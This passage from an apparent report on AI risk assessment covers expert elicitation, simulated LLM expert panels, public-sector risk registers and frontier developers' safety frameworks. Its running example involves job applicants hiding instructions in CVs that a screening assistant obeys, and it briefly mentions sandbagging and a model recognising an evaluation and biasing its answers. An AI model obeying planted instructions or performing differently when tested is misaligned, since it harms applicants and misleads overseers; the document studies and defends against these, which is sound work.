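If 900 of 10,000 draws show a loss of more than 30 interviews, the body can report a 9% chance of losing more than 30. A manager who saw only the figure of 12 wouldn't know that 48 was possible.

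When there are several experts, Murray and colleagues pick one at random for each draw and take every value from that person. This matters because an expert who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the next. Suppose one expert gives two steps a 10% chance each and another gives them 50% each. Their estimates imply a 1% and a 25% chance of passing both steps, which average 13%. Averaging each step first would instead give 30% × 30%, or 9%.

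### Combining experts who disagree

Choosing an expert at random, with each equally likely, gives the same probability as averaging all the experts' probabilities. Other ways of combining them can lead to a different decision. Suppose the public body will stop managers from pasting in CVs if the chance of losing more than 30 interviews in a year is above 10%. Three experts put that chance at 2%, 10% and 30%.

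The average is 14%, so the body stops the practice. The median is 10%, exactly on the limit. A third rule converts each probability *p* into odds, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), and takes the geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product:

$$\sqrt[3]{\frac{0.02}{0.98} \times \frac{0.10}{0.90} \times \frac{0.30}{0.70}} \approx 0.099$$

Odds of 0.099 correspond to a probability of 0.099 ÷ 1.099, or about 9%. Under this rule managers can continue, even though no expert has changed their estimate.

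The plain average makes sense if one of the three experts is right and nobody knows which. However, it barely changes when a small estimate becomes much smaller. If the lowest estimate fell from 2% to 0.02%, the average would only drop to 13.3%, whereas the geometric mean of the odds would fall to about 2%. That drop is reasonable if the expert has good evidence for such a low figure. But an expert who answers 0% would pull the geometric mean to zero whatever the others thought, and it seems unwise to let one overconfident optimist rule out a severe risk.

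No rule is best in every case, but the body should at least choose one before it sees the estimates. Otherwise, anyone who wants a particular decision can look for the rule that produces it.

### Weighting experts by past accuracy

The rules so far treat every expert as equally reliable. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that tests the experts first. The analyst asks each expert questions whose answers the analyst knows but the expert doesn't. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that the truth should fall below the low value 5% of the time and above the high value 5% of the time. An expert whose ranges miss about one answer in ten is well calibrated, while one whose ranges miss half the answers is overconfident and gets little or no weight. The method also rewards narrow ranges, because a range as wide as 0% to 100% always contains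 the answer but doesn't help the analyst estimate it.

The weights can matter as much as the averaging rule. If the expert who said 2% did best and the weights were 70%, 20% and 10%, the combined estimate would be 6.4%. If the expert who said 30% did best and the weights were reversed, it would be 23.2%.

Performance weights don't always change the result much, though. Bamber and colleagues (2019) used Cooke's method with 22 specialists to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that, for 2050 with high warming, the performance-weighted median was close to the equal-weighted median.

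The test questions need to resemble the real one. In the job-application case, the body could ask how many low-scoring applications managers opened last month and check the answers against the log. For a risk without precedent, few similar questions have answers that can be checked. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts cybersecurity, where experts can draw on decades of recorded breaches and software flaws, with biological attacks, where they have to reason about events that haven't happened. An analyst could use questions on related topics, such as how well the next AI model will score on a laboratory test. But someone who predicts test scores well may be poor at predicting what a determined attacker would do with the model.

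### From a benchmark score to a probability

Developers' policies mostly set limits on what a model can do, which leaves open how much more likely harm becomes when a model's test score rises. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, studied this question in a small pilot using the IDEA protocol. In their scenario, a criminal group breaks into a large company to steal data or money, and the pilot covered the step in which the group creates and deploys malicious software. Forecasters in another study had given criminals without AI a 25% chance of succeeding at this step.

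The experts looked at five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security puzzles. The easiest had taken the fastest human team seven minutes, and the hardest five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success with help from an AI model that could solve that task but nothing harder. They were to assume that the criminals could get around the model's safeguards.

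The two-hour workshop took place online. For each puzzle, participants had seven and a half minutes to read and make a first estimate, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise. The researchers invited 20 experts, and nine took part. Two of them left after the first hour, and the researchers later excluded two others who had misunderstood the question, so only five people's answers remained for the harder puzzles.

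The experts put the chance of success at 30–35% for the AI models available at the end of 2024, and at 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. These figures cover only one of several steps, so they are much higher than the chance of a complete attack.

Most of the spread came from disagreement between the experts' two groups. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that the puzzles were too tidy to show much about real attacks, and that few people know how to use a model effectively for such work. Lorenz and Fritz calculate that the groups' estimates were 16.6 percentage points apart on average.

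Within each group, discussion brought estimates closer together. One member of Group B lowered their estimate for the easiest puzzle from 75% to 30% after five minutes of discussion. Group A's estimates for the fourth puzzle ranged from 40% to 60% before discussion and from 55% to 60% after it. With only Group A, the researchers would have seen near-agreement and no sign that other qualified people disagreed. This is a good reason to run two groups even when experts are scarce.

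The design had other weaknesses. The puzzles came in order of difficulty, and some participants felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. Participants also disagreed about whether "solve" meant once or reliably. Some pointed out that a puzzle can take a long time because it is tedious rather than hard. Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles of this kind won't settle the disagreement. They recommend uplift studies, in which researchers compare what people can do with and without a model.

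### SaferAI's fuller method

The December 2025 method extends the pilot from one step to a whole scenario. Murray and colleagues define "solve" as succeeding more than nine times out of ten. They give experts practice in estimating and bring in superforecasters to question the experts' reasoning. Each expert considers about five levels of AI ability for most parts of the scenario, which may have dozens of parts. To save time, the experts skip any step with more than an 85% chance of success without AI, since AI could add little. One scenario can still take up to a month of part-time work.

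*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI in one of them. The researchers also had language models play experts to estimate many more parts, and one human expert checked these estimates for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk. In some scenarios the increase came mostly from more attempts, and in others mostly from each attempt being more likely to succeed or more damaging.

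The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from one attack, than about probabilities, partly because quantities can vary over a much wider range. If two experts give a step a 20% and a 40% chance, their final estimates differ by a factor of two. If they expect 50 and 5,000 attempts, the estimates differ by a factor of 100. An organisation with a limited budget should therefore probably look for data on the quantities first. The experts also disagreed more as the puzzles got harder, so their estimates were least certain for the most capable models.

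Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that other experts could find specific estimates to dispute, which is difficult when a report describes a risk only as "significant".

### Simulated expert panels

A month per scenario is slow when new models appear every few months. Lorenz and Fritz note that a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, and that a risk assessment of five US nuclear plants involved several hundred experts and took multiple years. Scalable Delphi replaces all the people with language models. Five copies of a model each play a specialist, such as a threat analyst or a compliance officer, and give an estimate with reasons. Another copy plays the organiser and summarises the answers between rounds.

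Nobody knows the true probability of most AI risks, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on questions with known answers. They took published results for AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one result at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the rest. The panels answered only once in this test. Panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two models from 2025, were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the remaining results would have been off by 12 to 20 points. Two of the three benchmarks came out after the models' training data ended, so the panels are unlikely to have memorised those answers.

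When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the estimates became nearly useless. The panels had evidently been using what they knew about each agent, as a human expert would. But this was a fairly easy test, because the panels could see a table of similar results, and nobody has such a table for how often criminals succeed with a new model.

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies that had used human experts.

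| Human study | Where the simulated panels came close | Where they differed |
|---|---|---|
| The 2025 pilot with security puzzles | GPT-5.1 was 5.0 points from Group A on average | Claude Opus 4.1 was 12.8 points from Group A |
| One of SaferAI's attack scenarios | Most probabilities | Numbers of attackers and attempts |
| Ice sheets and sea-level rise | Both panels became less certain for later dates, as people did | For 2050 with high warming, both expected about 65 mm, against 120 mm for people |

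The first row is weaker evidence than it looks because the human groups were 16.6 points apart, so a simulated panel could be close to one group and still be wrong. Both simulated panels also gave 51–61% for the puzzle that people had considered tedious, compared with 30–39% from people. The panels may have taken the long solving time at face value.

The two simulated panels' estimates of sea levels in 2300 differed by a factor of 2.6. People also disagree most about long horizons and open-ended counts, so simulated panels are least dependable on the questions where an organisation would most like a second opinion. An organisation can't correct the figures by always adjusting them in one direction, because SaferAI's simulated experts tended to give lower estimates of uplift than people did, while Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates on the counts.

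Simulated panels also seem overconfident. In the test with known answers, their plausible ranges contained the true value only 39–80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. On SaferAI's scenario, feedback narrowed the gap between specialists running on the same model from 2.4 points to 0.5. Different models playing the same specialist stayed more than four points apart. Five copies of one model are therefore closer to one expert than to five. An organisation would learn more by using several models and checking how far their first answers differ.

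The main advantage of a simulated panel is that it is easy to rerun. In SaferAI's scenario, the simulated experts estimated suspiciously low payments from victims, and their written reasoning showed why. The instructions listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and a payment of $550,000 from those who do. Most of the experts multiplied the two and started from $165,000, although the question was only about victims who pay. The same double counting could spoil the estimate for hidden instructions. Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question and reran the panel, which was far easier than reconvening nine human specialists would have been. GPT-5.1's estimates then came within 6% of the human median.

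### Weekly automated forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* produces new estimates every week. Several leading AI models each search the web and submit probabilities with a short explanation and their main sources. The public dashboard covers the overall risk of a catastrophe, the risk of one caused by AI, and biological and cyber risks.

The institute presents AIRO as a supplement to asking people. It notes that the best models are now almost as accurate as superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test that compares forecasts with what later happened. This is evidence of skill at forecasting events whose outcomes people can check. A forecaster who is good at predicting elections and prices may still be badly wrong about a catastrophe with no precedent, and decades could pass without anyone being able to tell that a probability of 0.3% was ten times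 too high.

Weekly updates let a reader see whether a major event moved the forecast. However, adding a new model to the ensemble could also move it, so the institute would need to run the old and new models side by side for a while to tell which was the cause.

AIRO also examines how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. These comparisons may be more reliable than the probabilities themselves. If a model generally overestimates risk, it will probably do so in both cases, and some of the error will cancel out.

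### Objections to the numbers

Jackson, Raman and colleagues' *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Several of them work at SaferAI, so the objections come partly from people who build these models.

Most current risk models treat their parts as independent, but the parts rarely are. In the job-application case, if hidden instructions work well, word will spread and more applicants will try them. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In one, the assistant receives 50 hidden instructions a year and obeys 10% of them. In the other, it receives 350 and obeys 50%. Multiplying the average number received (200) by the average rate (30%) gives 60 obeyed instructions a year. But the two situations produce 5 and 175, which average 90. An analyst could add the link to the model, but would then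 have to estimate its strength too. The number of possible links also grows quickly, from 10 pairs in a model with five parts to 45 in a model with ten.

**Missing scenarios.** An analyst can only add up the scenarios in the model, so the total is usually a minimum. This is especially a problem for novel risks. SaferAI's classification of attackers, targets and methods allowed 560 combinations. The team chose a few of these, favouring kinds of attack that had happened before. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this bias and argue that entirely new combinations were probably a small part of the risk over the following 12 months. That may be right for one year, but the argument gets weaker as AI changes what attackers can do. Murray and colleagues also say that their method probably underestimates risks where a few rare attacks cause most of the damage, and that analysts should model those risks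 separately.

**Weak validation.** Insurers can check a flood model against past floods, but nobody can check a model of an AI catastrophe that way. Even comparing the risk with a world without AI is getting harder, because attackers now use AI in ways that nobody records. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking individual steps instead. An uplift study can test whether novices do better with an AI model, and SaferAI hopes to publish its predictions before such studies report. The public body could test its assistant in an afternoon by giving it 50 test CVs that contain hidden instructions. The share of hidden instructions it follows would replace the IT officer's guess of 30%.

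**False precision.** Every step added to a model needs another estimate, which can introduce more error even as the model looks more scientific. If experts overestimate the probability of each of ten steps by 10%, the final probability is about 2.6 times too high. Some workshop participants doubted that complex models are worth building while the data are so poor. Reporting "somewhere between 1% and 10%" may be more honest than reporting "4.3%".

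Jackson and colleagues worry that a more capable model simulating experts might recognise the exercise as an evaluation and bias its answers. They also expect policymakers to trust the model's estimates less than human ones, even when both are equally accurate.

### Using rough estimates to compare safeguards

These objections matter less when an institution is choosing between safeguards. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models can give very different estimates of annual damage and still rank the possible safeguards in the same order.

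Suppose two analysts estimate how many interviews the public body's applicants lose because of hidden instructions. The first uses the earlier figures. The second expects 400 attempts, a 60% chance that the assistant obeys and a 70% chance that the manager doesn't notice. The body is considering two measures. An on-screen warning would reduce by a fifth the share of managers who fail to notice. Software that removes hidden text would cut the share that reaches the assistant from 80% to 10%.

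| | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 12 | 134 |
| Warning | 10 | 108 |
| Software | 1.5 | 17 |

The two analysts start from figures that differ by a factor of 11, but both would choose the software. The number of attempts multiplies every row equally, so it doesn't change their order.

The analysts agree closely because they make the same assumptions about how well each safeguard works. If the software missed most hidden text, or if applicants switched to a trick that it doesn't detect, the warning might turn out better. The body would therefore do better to test the software than to argue about the number of attempts. The analysts' agreement would be more convincing if they had built their models separately and divided the scenario into different steps.

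Rough estimates are much less useful when an institution has set a limit. If the body will accept at most 20 lost interviews a year, it needs no safeguard based on the first analyst's figures, but must install the software based on the second's. Jackson and colleagues say that decisions about limits may need cautious assumptions and upper estimates. By that standard, the body should plan for 134 lost interviews until it has tested the assistant and counted the attempts.

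## How deploying organisations act on elicited risks

Someone at the public body had to choose the limit of 20 lost interviews in the last example, rather than estimate it. Someone also needs the authority to stop managers from pasting in CVs if the estimates exceed that limit. A risk register doesn't give anyone that authority, so an organisation that uses AI also needs a procedure for deciding what to do about each entry.

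### Roles and questions in the UK toolkit

The UK Government's AI Risk Management Toolkit sets out a risk management procedure for public bodies. An AI governance officer ideally leads the work, and senior leaders decide how much risk is acceptable. The rest of the team consists of data staff, engineers, security staff, lawyers, experts in the task and end users. One person can fill several roles, which helps small organisations.

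This team would know far more about hiring than an IT department does, but it has no obvious place for a job applicant. The toolkit's end users are people who use an AI product, and applicants don't use the assistant. The public body would have to invite them separately.

The team works through questions in nine categories: finance, legal compliance, transparency, fairness, accountability, contestability (whether people can challenge an outcome), technical robustness, security, and people and the environment. Some of these questions would have led to risks that the workshop found. One is whether any variable could stand in for a protected characteristic such as sex. Career breaks could stand in for sex because women take more of them than men. Another is how people can seek redress for harm, which should lead the team to the managers' deleted chats.

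Under the toolkit, teams should repeat the assessment when necessary, for example after trial releases or when the underlying model changes. Managers started sifting without a trial release or model update, so neither trigger would have prompted a new assessment. The toolkit also mentions changes in how people use a system, but somebody has to notice them first. Systems already in use are easy to overlook. According to the Queensland Parliament, the state's Auditor-General recommended after a 2025 audit that it be made clearer when and how often public bodies should repeat the state's AI risk assessment, including for existing systems.

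### What a board approves when it sets risk appetite

Before choosing a treatment, the team compares each risk with the organisation's risk appetite, which the toolkit says the departmental board should ideally approve. There are five levels, and a board can choose a different one for each category. This is how they apply to fairness, in shortened form:

| Level | Unfair discrimination the organisation will risk |
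|---|---|
| Averse | None |
| Minimal | A low chance, if the project is essential and significant safeguards exist |
| Cautious | Little chance of a significant effect, if the benefits outweigh the risk |
| Open | Some potential, if the benefits outweigh the risk and controls exist |
| Eager | A high risk, if the benefits could be exceptional |

The choice between "minimal" and "cautious" could decide whether the public body keeps using the assistant to sift job applications. The assistant is convenient but hardly essential, since the body hired people for years without it. A board that chose "minimal" would have to end the practice even if the assistant did well in tests, while a board that chose "cautious" could allow it.

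The levels are less helpful on likelihood, since "low chance" and "little chance" mean much the same. The guidance also doesn't match the levels to its scores from 1 to 25, so someone has to decide whether the career-break risk, which scored 16, is too high for a cautious organisation. For harm to people and the environment, the levels seem to be out of order, because "averse" rules out projects with a high chance of harm, while "minimal" allows only those with a low chance.

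The UK Government tells organisations to adapt these examples, and the public body should replace them with limits it can check. For instance, the board could require a person to read every application before anyone rejects it. Unlawful discrimination would remain unlawful however eager the board's stated risk appetite was.

### Avoid, limit, transfer or accept

**Avoiding** the career-break risk would mean banning managers from using the assistant on applications, but they might then turn to a worse chatbot. The Ontario government had approved only one generative AI website for its staff, Microsoft Copilot Chat. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that Copilot Chat accounted for about 6% of staff use of popular generative AI sites between April and August 2025. The public body would therefore have to block other chatbots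 and give managers time to read the applications themselves, which would take ten hours for 200 applications at three minutes each.

To **limit** the risk, the body could keep the assistant and have second assessors check a sample of rejections, but a sample may not be enough. In one worked example from *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), staff review 600 of 1,644 cases a day, and the modelled loss is still $827,820, above the risk appetite of $300,000.

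**Transferring** the risk could mean a contract in which the supplier pays the body's legal costs. That would protect the budget, but applicants who missed out on an interview still wouldn't get one. Telling staff that they use the system's outputs at their own risk also counts as transference in the toolkit. Managers would then be responsible for checking 200 scores without any more time to do it.

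Accepting a risk is appropriate if it falls within the organisation's tolerance. The risk register should then record who accepted it, why and until when, so that later readers can tell an accepted risk from a forgotten one.

The UK Government adds that teams often forget to plan what they will do if a risk materialises. The public body also needs to do something for applicants whom managers have already rejected, whatever it decides about future vacancies.

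### Deciding the job-application case

Before it runs any tests, the public body can decide whether to suspend scoring. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* describes a decision gate with a separate result for insufficient evidence, which applies only if nothing has already failed. A missing mandatory control is an automatic failure. Managers have been deleting their chats, so if the body treats record-keeping as mandatory, it must suspend scoring now, even if it hasn't proved bias.

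The chief operating officer will make the longer-term decision. The head of HR owns the risk and must carry out the treatment, but shouldn't also be the judge, because HR benefits from faster hiring. Before the tests begin, the chief operating officer writes down which results would lead to which decision:

| Decision | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Allow scoring | Career breaks barely affect scores, second assessors find few wrongful rejections, managers open low-scoring applications, and the supplier gives notice of updates |
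| Restrict the assistant to other hiring tasks | Scoring fails any of these tests, but managers read every application themselves when scores aren't available |
| End all use in hiring | Managers keep ranking applicants with the assistant, or its other hiring work also puts some applicants at a disadvantage |

For the first test, the IT officer takes 200 CVs from clearly qualified people and makes a copy of each, adding only a career break. Suppose the assistant wrongly puts 4 of the originals and 26 of the copies below the cut. The error rate is then 2% for the originals and 13% for the copies, a gap of 11 percentage points.

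*Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), a reference model from the UK's Central Digital and Data Office, sets default limits for services that triage people or decide on their eligibility, which resemble sifting. It requires at least 92% accuracy and a gap of no more than five points between protected groups. Departments may set stricter limits but need approval for looser ones. The assistant's overall accuracy is 92.5% (370 correct out of 400), so it would pass on accuracy but fail on the gap. Career breaks aren't a protected characteristic, though, and a test that compared only men and women might have found a smaller gap.

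Scoring has failed, so the chief operating officer restricts the assistant to drafting job adverts and interview questions. Managers may not give it applications. The body splits each large batch between two managers so that they have time to read everything. The chats are gone, but HR still has the applications for recent vacancies, so second assessors re-mark the rejected ones and the body contacts anyone who deserved an interview.

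The finished entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The assistant marks down career breaks, managers reject qualified people without reading their applications, and those people lose interviews |
| Owner | Head of HR |
| Appetite | Cautious: nobody is rejected unread, and any scoring tool must show a gap of five points or less |
| Treatment | Avoid scoring; limit the assistant to tasks that don't involve applications |
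| Sign-off | Chief operating officer, after advice from the equality adviser and a lawyer |
| Monitoring | Monthly log of applications opened; second assessors re-mark a sample of rejections |
| Review | After six months, or sooner if managers open fewer than 95% of applications or someone proposes a new hiring use |

The decision also deals with two other risks the workshop identified. If the assistant never sees an application, a hidden instruction can't inflate a score, and an update can't change the ranking halfway through a batch. The fourth risk, missing records, remains until managers write down their own reasons for each rejection.

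If the supplier later improves the assistant and the body wants to try scoring again, the body would need to repeat the tests after every update. Under CDDO's model, a service pauses by default whenever a supplier changes the underlying AI model, until someone revalidates it. A body can't follow this rule if it gets no notice of updates.

The model is less clear about who approves a launch. One passage gives the decision to a departmental assurance board, while another makes a single senior owner accountable, who only consults the board. The public body should name one decision maker, because otherwise the board and the owner could each say the other was responsible in a dispute.

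### Sharing risks through a central log

The UK Government encourages departments to keep a central log of AI risks and share it with two teams, one in the Government Digital Service and one in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The teams would use the logs to decide which risks most need central work on their causes and treatments. A shared log could reveal patterns that don't show up in any single employer's register, such as a thousand employers marking applicants down for the same career breaks.

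Sharing is voluntary, and a department may not want to report that it has been rejecting people unfairly. The entries also need enough detail to compare. If three departments report the same fault in the same assistant, the central teams can raise it with the supplier, but 50 reports of "AI bias" might describe 50 different problems. The toolkit came out only in September 2026, so it is too early to judge whether the log works.

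### Ontario's AI scribes

A health-care case from Ontario shows that an organisation can identify a risk and still not act on it. AI scribes record conversations between patients and health professionals and turn them into medical notes. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, approved 20 vendors to sell these systems to health-care providers.

During the selection, each vendor's system processed the same two simulated consultations, and medical professionals reviewed the notes. According to the Auditor General of Ontario, they found errors in the notes from all 20 approved vendors. Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine produced notes with invented information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

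Supply Ontario's scoring of the bids gave these findings little influence. Accuracy was worth 20 points out of 530, while a presence in Ontario was worth 159. Vendors needed 371 points in total, but there was no minimum score for any single criterion at this stage. A vendor could have scored zero for accuracy, bias controls and system security and still earned up to 437 points.

Doctors received guidance to check the notes, but the systems didn't require them to confirm that they had. The auditor recommended minimum scores for accuracy, bias and security, and a sign-off feature for doctors. Like a severity override in a risk matrix, a minimum score prevents strong results elsewhere from cancelling out a serious failure. The audit doesn't report whether any patient was harmed, and the systems may have improved since the tests.

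*Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026), by the Audit Office of New South Wales, describes how Transport for NSW, the state's transport agency, introduced cameras that use AI to detect seatbelt offences. The agency consulted the Privacy Commissioner, and parliament changed the law before penalties began. At least three people review an image before a driver gets a fine. The project went through the state's AI assessment framework, but the agency already had experience with cameras that detect mobile phone use, so it might have added many of these controls without the assessment.

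General-purpose assistants may get less attention than single-purpose AI projects. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) found that the state's transport department had set up governance for its own camera programme but not for QChat, an AI assistant, and had not done a dedicated ethical risk assessment of either. Unlike a camera programme, which has a budget and a project team, an assistant can come into wide use in an organisation without anyone proposing a project.

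### Where elicited risks get lost

Vague wording is the easiest problem to fix, because the workshop's template already requires a source, an event and a consequence, which rules out entries such as "AI bias". Setting a numerical threshold for action also helps. The evidence for a control can be just as vague. For example, Supply Ontario asked vendors to describe how they reduced bias but didn't ask for test results.

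Other entries lack an owner. Ontario's government had not decided who would track AI projects once a steering committee had endorsed them. Mallesons' *AI governance in government* reports that a national audit in Australia found the tax office still needed clearly defined roles for its adoption of AI. The usual remedy is to name one person, who also needs a deadline and the power to pause the system. Naming someone may not achieve much on its own. All ten agencies that the Audit Office of New South Wales examined had considered who was accountable for AI, but only five had reviewed their risk management frameworks to take account of AI.

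If an organisation hasn't set a risk appetite, the people assessing a risk can choose a limit just above its score. Diana Burley of American University said at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) that organisations should have boundaries for acceptable risk beforehand and apply them to AI tools. The widely used framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends no safety thresholds, so organisations can't copy their boundaries from it.

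Teams can be tempted to lower a score to keep it under the limit. If every risk that scores 15 or more goes to the board, a team can keep the career-break risk away from it by lowering the likelihood from 4 to 3, which cuts the score from 16 to 12. The Netherlands Court of Audit concluded in *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) that government organisations had an incentive to classify their AI systems as low risk. The public body could keep every earlier score in the register, require a written reason for each reduction, and have someone outside the team check a sample. Teams could still lower a score when new evidence justified it, as it often does.

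Novel risks can get lost when the form has no category for them. One example is the risk, identified with the Futures Wheel, that CVs written for the assistant become too alike for managers to tell people apart. The assistant is working, no group is obviously at a disadvantage and nobody has broken a law, so the risk does not clearly fit any of the toolkit's nine categories. A team under time pressure might drop it or file it under a misleading category. An "unclassified" section would prevent this, provided the governance officer is responsible for every entry and reviews them on a fixed date. Several similar entries would be a reason to create a new category.

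### Evidence that registers change decisions

There is little evidence that AI risk registers change what organisations do. Most audits check whether the paperwork exists, and it is often missing. Dutch government organisations told the Netherlands Court of Audit that they had not weighed risks against opportunities for more than half of their 433 AI systems. At the US Internal Revenue Service, inspectors found no documented impact assessment for two of five important AI uses, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026).

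Incomplete inventories of AI systems can also give false reassurance. Four of the ten New South Wales agencies listed only AI uses that had gone through the state's assessment, so any unassessed use would be missing. MeriTalk's *USDA AI Systems Lack Key Cybersecurity Controls, OIG Finds* reports that the US agriculture department relied on staff to declare their AI uses once a year. The department's inspector general warned that this could create a false sense of security, and found that 73 of the 82 declared uses lacked the required security authorisation.

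The best evidence that deploying organisations change their decisions in response to risks comes from a US federal rule. In April 2025, OMB, the White House budget office, told federal agencies to adopt minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI and to stop using any such system whose risks they couldn't properly reduce. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported what agencies had done by the deadline, 3 April 2026. The Department of Veterans Affairs had retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to development, leaving 90 in operation. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not comply.

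Other agencies reclassified uses of AI as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this for a records system, and the Department of Energy did it for two uses at a national laboratory, including Microsoft's Copilot assistant. This exempted Energy's two uses from the safeguards. The reclassifications may have been correct, since an office assistant usually does low-stakes work. But a manager could use the same assistant to sift job applications, and a single label for the whole assistant doesn't account for that, so agencies would do better to classify each use.

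This suggests that a requirement to comply or stop can affect decisions and also makes a lower classification more attractive. OMB's rule combined inventories, safeguards, public reporting and a deadline, so this isn't a test of risk registers. Some of the systems might also have ended without the rule.

There is even less research on individual remedies. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System*, a study of hospital nurses in Romania, examined four governance measures on the wards. Correct use of the AI system rose from 22% with none of them to 83% with all four. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, each extra measure multiplied the odds of correct use by 1.32, but the 95% interval ran from 0.77 to 2.24, so the measures may have helped substantially or not at all.

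None of these sources tests whether clearer wording, named owners, a preset risk appetite, checks on lowered scores or an "unclassified" section leads to better decisions about AI. The case for these measures rests on common sense and on failures that auditors have found. An organisation could start collecting better evidence by adding a column to its risk register for what changed because of each entry. If the column is still empty after a year, either existing controls were already good enough or nobody with authority is using the register. Interviews with the risk owners should show which explanation is right.

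## How developers and regulators act on elicited risks

The public body in the job-application case can decide how its managers use the assistant, but not what the model can do. The company that trains the model chooses which severe risks to test for and which results would delay a release. In the EU, regulators now set rules for how companies make these choices, though the companies still choose their own limits.

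### How a risk becomes a tracked category

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which list a few severe risks and a capability threshold for each. To add a new risk, staff have to describe how the model could lead to the harm (a threat model), identify the capability that would make this possible, and find a way to test for it. The threshold is the level of capability at which the harm becomes feasible.

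Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes an ability a "Tracked Category" only if its risk meets all five criteria below. The last column applies them to biased scoring of job applications.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Biased scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal route from the ability to severe harm | A clear route to harm, but not on this scale |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for harm | Yes, for example with paired CVs |
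| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No |
| Net new | Nobody could cause the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021 | Doubtful, since biased hiring software is older than that |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly undo it | Mostly no, since an employer can re-mark applications |

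Biased scoring would therefore stay off the list, and OpenAI would have to deal with it through its other safety work. An ability that fails a criterion but could still contribute to severe harm can become a "Research Category". One example is sandbagging, where a model performs differently in safety tests than in real use. OpenAI develops threat models and tests for these abilities and may add them to the list later.

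OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a risk on 15 April 2025, when it released version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. It said that persuasion risks didn't fit the new criteria and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. It now handles them by prohibiting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse. OpenAI didn't specify which criterion persuasion failed. The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable seems a likely candidate, because a loss of trust in elections would be slow and might be repairable.

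Google DeepMind tracks "harmful manipulation" in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), though it describes its threshold for this risk as exploratory and the research as young. One company can therefore consider a risk important enough to track even if another leaves it off its list because it is too poorly defined.

### Three frameworks compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) differs from both. Each company revises its framework often, so the table gives the date of the version it describes.

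| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) | Anthropic (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks with thresholds | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
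| Basis for adding a risk | Five published criteria | Company research on where significant or severe harm is most likely | Potential for the most severe harms, with criteria explained in regular Risk Reports |
| Who proposes changes | Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders | No named role | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who decides on a release | Company leadership, with oversight from a board committee | "The appropriate governance function" | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
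| What a threshold triggers | Safeguards before release at "High"; safeguards during development, or a halt, at "Critical" | A review of the remaining risk, plus a written safety case at "critical" levels | Planned safeguards and a published risk analysis |

Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, but the other two companies track them. If an expert persuaded all three that a new kind of cyberattack was possible, only those two would have an existing category for it.

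Google DeepMind identifies risks from its own taxonomies, its staff's expertise and outside research. It sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels so that it can prepare a response before a model reaches them. In April 2026 it also added lower "tracked" levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. However, it requires safeguards against misuse only before releasing a model outside the company. If a model reaches a misuse threshold, Google can still use it internally and develop it further, provided its security is adequate.

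According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 replaced this firmer rule in February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety at each threshold. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports the reasoning of Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan that if one laboratory stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace.

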